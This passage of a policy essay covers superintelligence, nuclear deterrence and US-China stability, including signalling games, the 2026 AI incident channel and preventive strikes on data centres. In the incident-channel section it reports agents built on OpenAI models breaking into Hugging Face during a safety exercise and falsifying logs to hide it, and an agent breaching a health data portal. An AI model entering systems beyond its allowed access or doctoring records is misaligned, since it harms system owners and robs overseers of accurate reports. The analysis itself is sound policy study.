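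Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a government expecting a sudden transition might still attack. He argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government expects one, citing American officials' assumption that they can stay ahead and the gradual competition described in most reports on official Chinese thinking. He was writing in February, and by July employees of the leading AI companies were publicly warning that automated research could accelerate AI beyond human control, a scenario much closer to the sudden transition he considers unlikely.

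### What hardening would protect

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws more directly on nuclear planning, where a force rides out an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, which might otherwise lead that adversary to act aggressively.

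In AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller propose to put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for later. They don't propose trying to win the race, because they think a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger. Since they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, they don't propose restricting AI either.

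Hardening data centres conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave them unfortified. Whether hardening is wise probably depends on what the data centres are used for. Protecting computers that run hospitals and military logistics is like putting interceptors around missile silos, in that it makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone. But protecting a project that is about to produce a decisive strategic advantage is more like building a shield over a whole country, because a rival that sees the construction has a reason to attack before it is finished.

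The plan to counter new weapons is more reassuring, because neither side would gain as much by being first if each could withstand the other's AI-enabled weapons. But for this to work, China would need effective defences too. American defences alone could make China feel less secure.

A country might want resilience even if it had no rivals. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore concludes that countries should compete over AI's net benefits, after subtracting the damage from these accidents.

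Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI produces benefits of 10 a year. A country that gets it first but loses 4 a year to accidents gains 60 over ten years. A country that starts two years later and loses only 1 a year gains 72 over the same period. If governments believed that a later, safer start could bring larger gains, they would find coming second more tolerable and have less reason to race. But the calculation assumes that the second country is still free to enjoy its gains, and a state facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would doubt that.

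### When a rival should believe a promise

Hardening doesn't tell a rival what the United States would do with superintelligence. Patell and Guest study whether it could credibly promise restraint, by which they mean not using AI to end another country's sovereignty even if it could. They adapt a signalling game that Fearon published in 1997. State A is on its way to a decisive advantage, and State B might attack to prevent it:

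1. A is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which, but B knows only the odds. A sends a signal that costs *m*.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. War costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If A holds back, both sides score zero. If A exploits it, B loses V_B, which is more than *c*. An aggressive A gains V_D, while a restrained A gains nothing.

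Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in a war, and that if A came to dominate B, B would lose 100 and an aggressive A would gain 50. Without a signal, B's expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability that A is aggressive, so B attacks if it puts that probability above 20%.

A might try to prove its good intentions by spending money it can't get back. If A is restrained, it would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but if it is aggressive, it would pay up to 70, because avoiding the war also lets it collect the 50. An aggressive A can therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from the payment.

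A penalty that A faces only if it breaks its word works better. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A that exploited its advantage would end up with −10, so it would do better to keep its promise. In general, the signal is believable if the penalty *m* is at least V_D. Both types of A send it, so B still can't tell them apart, but B doesn't need to, because neither type would gain by attacking later.

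The penalty does reveal A's type in one special case. An aggressive A might prefer war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will later build a superintelligence of its own. If the penalty is also large enough (at least 70 with these numbers), an aggressive A refuses it. B then knows that A is aggressive, so it attacks. The signal therefore prevents war only when A is restrained.

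| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI respect sovereignty | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if the penalty is at least V_D |
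| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth at least V_D |

### Measures that could carry the signal

Patell and Guest think a package of ordinary policies might reassure an uncertain rival, though no single policy would be enough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and tell Congress more about secret AI-derived weapons. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Regular diplomacy would help by showing whether American aims were changing, but private assurances prove little because a government can give them without meaning them.

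These policies mostly put the government's reputation at stake. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That wording might not cover an attack by autonomous systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

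Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. It is also hard to know how many chips would be enough, given how much richer superintelligence might make the United States.

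Other mechanisms would use machines to enforce the promise. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or a switch could cut power to military data centres if the United States struck first. The switch would have to be very hard to fool, since a false alarm could cripple US defences.

The strongest assurance would be a "foreclosure guarantee", Patell and Guest's term for one that would make domination impossible. For example, the AI might lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and a system that did refuse might still help build a successor that didn't. Even research that looks harmless could lead to new weapons.

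A rival would also need to know that no secret data centres were training other systems. Checking this could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, as a negotiated halt would. The strongest form of reassurance might therefore be nearly as intrusive as a halt. Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure would also make that reassurance harder to provide.

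### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China took a small step towards mutual reassurance in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' announcements, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November".

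The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had written before the summit that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

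Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. The Chinese summary of the talks included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

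In an interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent also said in the interview that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

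None of this penalizes a government that breaks its word, so in Patell and Guest's terms it is mostly cheap talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese officials may pay more attention to that. If China is less confident of catching up, it has more reason to fear an American lead.

The incident channel could still be useful, because AI agents have already entered outside systems without their developers intending it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

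If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, its engineers would see an attack coming from American computers and records falsified to hide it. They could easily mistake it for state sabotage. That would be especially dangerous under MAIM, because both governments would expect sabotage and might already have planned their response. With a quick call, Washington could explain what had happened and help the Chinese engineers stop the agents.

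But a government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed anything and included technical details the victim could check. This could mean revealing embarrassing or secret information. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst interviewed by VOA, thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect such information.

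Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, they might never discuss smaller accidental intrusions that look like espionage.

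### Promises that have to last

The main objection to reassurance is the commitment problem. A promise that one side makes before it gains a decisive advantage may not bind it afterwards. In the signalling game, a penalty of 60 is enough to deter domination when the gain from it is 50, but would not be enough if superintelligence raised that gain to 500.

A government's aims can change too. Suppose a restrained A becomes aggressive before the end of the game with probability *p*. B then waits only if *p* is at most *c*/V_B, or 20% with the earlier numbers. Patell and Guest apply this limit even to promises backed by a penalty, which seems too pessimistic. Under their own payoffs, a penalty of at least V_D would also restrain a state that turned aggressive later. The limit applies to signals that only reveal what A wants now, or to cases where the gain from domination comes to exceed the penalty.

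Patell and Guest accept that credible restraint would be very difficult if a rival were sure that the United States would both gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. But they argue that real governments are much less certain, which makes them slower to attack. In their game, B can tolerate a 20% chance that A is aggressive if it is certain that A will gain such an advantage, and a 40% chance if it thinks the odds of that are only 50%.

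The promise may not have to last forever either. If B expects to catch up within five years, it needs protection only until then. The United States could leave assets with a third party for that long, and the two countries could use the time to negotiate. This reply is strongest if the American lead is small or temporary, and much weaker if an intelligence explosion would make that lead permanent.

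Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from any such promise by avoiding a ruinous war, even if some Americans see it as a concession to an adversary. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

None of these assurances would satisfy people such as Scher and colleagues, who mainly fear losing control of the technology. A promise about how the United States would use a superintelligence means little if the United States can't control it.

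## Would superintelligence give one state decisive power over the others?

The argument from strategic stability depends on whether a nuclear power could still retaliate against a rival with superintelligence. If it could, the winner of an AI race might become far richer and have a much better army, but couldn't safely threaten the nuclear power's survival.

To gain decisive power, the first state to build superintelligence would have to find a way to prevent retaliation before rivals caught up or adapted their forces. Analysts disagree about whether it could find a way at all and whether it could do so in time.

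### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how an attacker could prevent retaliation in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. It could also combine these methods, as in the earlier example of the missile shield.

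Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are very quiet. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also lists satellites that use pulses of light to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine.

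Mobile missile launchers look easier to target. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at sorting such data. AI wouldn't have to find a launcher's exact position. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so a smaller search area means fewer warheads.

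AI might improve missile defence by helping to tell real warheads from decoys and to design lighter, cheaper interceptors. It might also be used in a cyberattack to blind early-warning systems or delay orders long enough for an attacker to destroy the weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that autonomous weapons could reach command posts and nuclear forces especially quickly.

Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about such weapons may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

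### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues). He uses "AGI" for everything from current AI to superintelligence.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. An AI boom that multiplied American wealth wouldn't change this. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

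AI would therefore have to make possible either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon lists many ways to frustrate both:

| What the attacker tries | What the defender can do |
|---|---|
| Find submarines | Station them in lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, or hide weapons on the seabed |
| Find launchers and bombers | Use decoys, keep some bombers in the air, bury spare weapons |
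| Shoot down missiles | Build missiles that change course unpredictably, use nuclear torpedoes, smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities |
| Hack command systems | Isolate them from outside networks, encrypt orders with printed random codes, program missiles before launch |

Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon asks why small nuclear devices couldn't be smuggled the way illegal drugs are.

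His main reason for expecting these measures to work is that a first strike has thousands of steps, nearly all of which have to succeed, and nobody can rehearse it. Even a superintelligence would have no real data from which to estimate its chances. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula that shows how much depends on that estimate. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

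V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize must then be worth about 122 if the chance of success is 90%, but only about 20 if it is 99%. A president who couldn't tell a 90% chance from a 99% chance wouldn't know whether to attack.

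The same paper concludes that this restraint disappears in an AGI race, because AGI gives the leader "absolute domination" and the loser can't retaliate. Fearon disputes that premise, and if he is right, the paper's model doesn't describe a race between nuclear powers with well-prepared forces.

Fearon also thinks intelligence has limits, because no computer can predict a general's private coin toss before the general acts on it. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors well enough for a first strike may be computationally impossible on any machine. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, but he and Lalwani note that many countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads or playing recordings of submarines underwater, need no advanced technology. Attackers and defenders can both use AI, and Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence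 Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use it for deception.

Destroying the enemy's leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to strike back if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically.

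Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or generals, though he thinks nuclear weapons would not be the main worry in that case. He argues that if people can assume any capability they like, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately. Racing wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

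Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair objection to treating Fearon's list as complete. But it gives no reason to think any particular new weapon is likely, and the defender could also invent new things.

### Cheap weapons and imperfect strikes

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is extremely difficult today but thinks the main obstacle is cost. He writes that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford to watch the oceans by satellite and to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The trailing state could add missiles, but each one might cost more than the interceptor needed to stop it. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens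 of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against launching one.

By his own figures, a tenfold saving may not be enough. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and the attacker gains the advantage once interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the defender could still add cheap decoys.

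Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Production makes up between 31% and 51% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI reduced all their other costs to zero, they would still spend about a third to a half of what they do now. But Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too. He cites star trackers, which help satellites orient themselves and can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand.

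He also doesn't discuss bombs that arrive by ship or truck. Against those, a better missile shield is no help.

The strike might not have to be perfect, however. Winter-Levy says nuclear strategists have long argued about this. Most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would be of little use, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. On that view, AI could give the leading state a lot of extra leverage well before it made a splendid first strike possible. How much leverage depends on what losses a president would accept.

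### Whether a lead would last

If AI improves gradually, a rival has time to respond. It can read published research, hire people who know the methods, train its own systems on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the model weights. It can also improve its nuclear forces instead of trying to catch up in AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. According to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough for a first strike that would destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal before it could be used, and the advantage was temporary.

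He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post on the same dispute, predicts that a state without comparable AI would eventually lose that contest and that its nuclear weapons would only delay the loss.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, give reasons in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* to worry that a defender would adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. With AI, science can move much faster. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as DeepMind's AlphaFold already does.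 Generous, Cook and Pruet recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed. They think this could probably preserve deterrence indefinitely, at the risk of an arms race.

They expect AI to be most useful for problems where a machine can try thousands of ideas and easily check each one, such as finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles. A complete first strike, however, can be fully tested only by fighting a nuclear war. AI could therefore make sudden progress on one part of the problem while the attacker remained unsure whether the whole strike would work.

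A lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability. Suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, and its rival reaches the same point four months later. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 40. For this to be decisive, the leader would have to turn more than three years' worth of research into working weapons within about four months, or use the head start to stop its rival from following. Slow factories and procurement would hold back both states. Software that finds missile launchers in data the leader already has would be much quicker to put into use than new weapons.

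### The evidence in 2026

In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With a gap that small, a state that fell behind in AI could mostly catch up just by waiting for new open models. But the estimate is weaker evidence about models that companies keep to themselves, and a government project would presumably keep its best system secret. Companies could also stop releasing open models if they thought the results were dangerous.

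The laboratories' own measures suggest that AI is doing a growing share of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

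A steady rise in the share of research done by AI could speed up research only a little for a long time and then a great deal. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This calculation ignores limits such as computing power.

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as large. If a 10% improvement led to a further 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 20%. A September 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This is the most direct evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but it describes conditions in 2026, and the laboratories' measures are changing within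 months.

That same month Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, senior figures at two of the companies best placed to cause one. Many researchers have expected something similar for years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

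The evidence so far is consistent with a lead of months that rivals can close. Fearon's argument looks strong if that remains true and nuclear powers maintain their forces. It is weaker if research becomes mostly automated and accelerates sharply, because many of his countermeasures take time to build. Even then, the leader would need to be confident that a strike it had never tested would work.

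### When a government is wrong about the balance

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching. Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, Chinese leaders who wrongly expected to lose their deterrent would have the same motive to attack as if their expectation were correct.

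Such a mistake is difficult to correct. The United States could insist that its AI couldn't find Chinese launchers, but it would say that whether or not it were true. Nobody can test the claim without launching a first strike, and proving it another way would reveal what American intelligence can see.

The leader can make the opposite mistake and trust a capability that doesn't work. Fearon doubts that overconfidence would lead to a planned attack in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

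Doubts about deterrence can be dangerous even if nobody attacks a data centre. A government that fears its missiles are vulnerable might prepare to launch them on the first warning, let junior commanders fire them, or move its mobile launchers faster. These steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make accidents more likely. Lalwani therefore wants officials to be careful when they talk about needing to be first to a "wonder weapon".

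### Observations that would change the estimate

Some developments should make a decisive advantage seem more likely:

- AI progress itself speeds up several times over, and not just the share of research that AI does.
- The gap between the leading developer and its closest rivals grows from months to years.
- A navy shows that it can follow its own submarines continuously, even when their crews use decoys.
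- The prices of interceptors and satellites fall much faster than the price of missiles.

Fearon's view would gain support if rivals stayed within a few months of the leader even after AI had taken over most research, or if AI-designed weapons took years to test and produce, as other weapons do. It would also gain support if decoys kept fooling the best detection systems, or if nuclear powers made their forces harder to find before anyone could threaten them.

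A policymaker should also ask whether such evidence would arrive in time to act on, a question the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends for AI policy in general. Evidence of missile defence would probably arrive in time, because other states would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit. But better analysis of existing intelligence could go unnoticed, as Winter-Levy points out. A state might learn to find its rival's launchers without building anything new, and the rival wouldn't know to hide them better.

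## Would a rival strike first?

A government may conclude that a rival's AI project threatens its survival and still decide not to attack it. It might think war would be worse than waiting, or it might expect to catch up. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied this choice in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined how AGI would affect relations between states if progress continued, but did not assess whether it is technically achievable.

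After considering three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Most writers on AI and strategic stability worry about the opposite case, in which the trailing state attacks before the leader can build AGI.

### The attacker's decision

A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive attacks as well as war, and an attack could stop well short of a war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes the four variables on which the decision depends:

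- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

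A rival's leaders would attack only if their judgements on all four variables favoured it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each judgement had an independent 30% chance of favouring an attack, all four would do so less than 1% of the time. If leaders then became 90% likely to expect a decisive shift in power, the figure would triple to about 2.4%. The real variables are probably linked, because a leader who is sure that AGI will be decisive will also accept higher costs to stop it. The chance of an attack could therefore be well above the product of the separate probabilities.

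### Why a monopoly might be the stronger motive

The four variables suggest some reasons why a state that already had AGI might be more willing to attack than a trailing state. It would have seen what the technology could do, whereas a trailing state would have to guess what an unfinished system could do. AGI might also have given it better cyberweapons or defences, so an attack would look less harmful to itself and more likely to succeed. A trailing state would be attacking an opponent that might soon become much stronger, or might secretly have done so already.

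The trailing state can also hope to catch up by theft or imitation. The leader has no similar way to keep its monopoly, which ends once any rival succeeds.

But a monopoly doesn't always make an attack attractive. A state with a decisive advantage might get what it wanted by threats alone, and a state with a small advantage would face the same risk of nuclear retaliation as before. The temptation to attack is probably greatest in between, when the leading state thinks it could attack fairly safely now but expects to lose that ability once its rival catches up.

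This is awkward for people who want the United States to build superintelligence first for the sake of stability. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept American terms once it had clearly lost the race. If Burdette and Demelash are right, that is also when an American government would be most tempted to attack China's remaining projects.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. CNAS considers the third phase the most dangerous, but warns that the phases may blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a definite moment that outsiders can observe. A government might then attack to protect a monopoly it had already lost, or to prevent one that was years away.

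### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have gone to war over another's AI project. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, where governments also had to decide whether to act before a feared weapon existed.

| Period | Possible attacker | Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States | Soviet Union | No, until August 1949 | Some Americans urged a preventive war, but there was none |
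| 1963–64 | United States | China | No | Officials studied an attack and decided against it |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes, a small number | Soviet officials hinted at a strike but did not carry one out |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| Before 2010 | United States and Israel, according to most accounts | Iran | No | The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran | No | Both bombed nuclear sites |

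The early nuclear age is the only period when one state held a monopoly on a weapon of this importance. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, and debate over preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States might start a war to bring about peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and soon after, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for advocating a preventive attack.

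NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. It judged that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender. By 1954, President Eisenhower's official policy also ruled out preventive war.

This history counts somewhat against the prediction that monopolies are especially dangerous, although it is a single case. As late as 1948 the United States had only a few dozen atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have responded to an American attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. A state with superintelligence might not face such limits. The moral objection to striking first would still apply, at least in a country where it could influence the government.

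Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to start another. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, but Israel suffered little direct harm. Iraq then built a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, so historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

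The attackers of Iran's nuclear programme began with Stuxnet, a computer worm they could deny using. It did damage for some time before anyone outside the operation identified it, and Iran did not go to war over it. Talks about limiting the programme did not protect it from later attack. On 13 June 2025, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing scientists and commanders. American bombers struck on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within two days of the American strikes.

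*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a 2010 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered doing so, from 1941 to 2000. It includes attacks that were only considered because completed attacks alone are too few to reveal much. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if it had previously fought the country that had it, if that country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests diverged.

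Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. From Washington, China looks like an autocratic rival with very different interests, although the two countries have not fought a war since Korea. But Fuhrmann and Kreps's cases mostly concern countries without nuclear weapons, so they can't show how often governments would attack a country that has hundreds.

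### When the target can retaliate

The Soviet Union came closest to testing this in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March, about four and a half years after China's first nuclear test. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear sites. China could have done far less damage to the Soviet Union than the United States could, and the Soviet government had more reason to attack than most, but it held back. China's small arsenal may have been enough to deter it, but the prospect of a long land war or the Americans' evident displeasure may also have deterred it.

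Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the countries that own them. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, and in June Ukraine used drones smuggled in by truck to damage Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with a nuclear strike. But both attacks took place during fighting that had already begun, and neither threatened the target's existence. They make a limited strike on a data centre somewhat easier to imagine, though a government that started a war to carry one out would be taking a much larger risk than India or Ukraine did.

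States would probably prefer cheap, deniable methods against a rival's AI project, as they have against nuclear programs. Between nuclear powers, the case for cyberattacks over bombs is even stronger. But the attacker could face far worse retaliation than attackers of nuclear programs did. Israel could bomb Osirak knowing that Iraq could not destroy Tel Aviv, while neither Washington nor Beijing could be that confident about the other.

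A data centre is also a less obvious target than a secret reactor. It usually belongs to a company, and the same computers might serve hospitals, banks and millions of customers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". An attacker would have to persuade its allies that training a computer program was grounds for war.

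Some American analysts nevertheless want their government to prepare for that decision. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes went further at an event about the report. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, he said that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or military strikes on Chinese data centres. The report also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would be much safer than bombing.

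### What the simulations show

The war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting, appears to be *Intelligence Rising*. Its players act for governments and leading AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The paper reports that races tended to be destabilising and that cybersecurity was often critical. Players also regularly made international agreements, though these often came under strain.

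The paper reports patterns that the game's facilitators noticed, not the results of a controlled experiment. Players are also told at the start that AI may become transformative, so they will take a rival's lead seriously, while a president who has heard the same claim from a company looking for investment might not.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which participants played American officials and discussed what to recommend to the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's leadership had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked the government for direct support.

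Participants had to judge whether either claim was true. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposed giving American laboratories access to secret government data. They also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American AI but damage stability with China. Those who believed in such an advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

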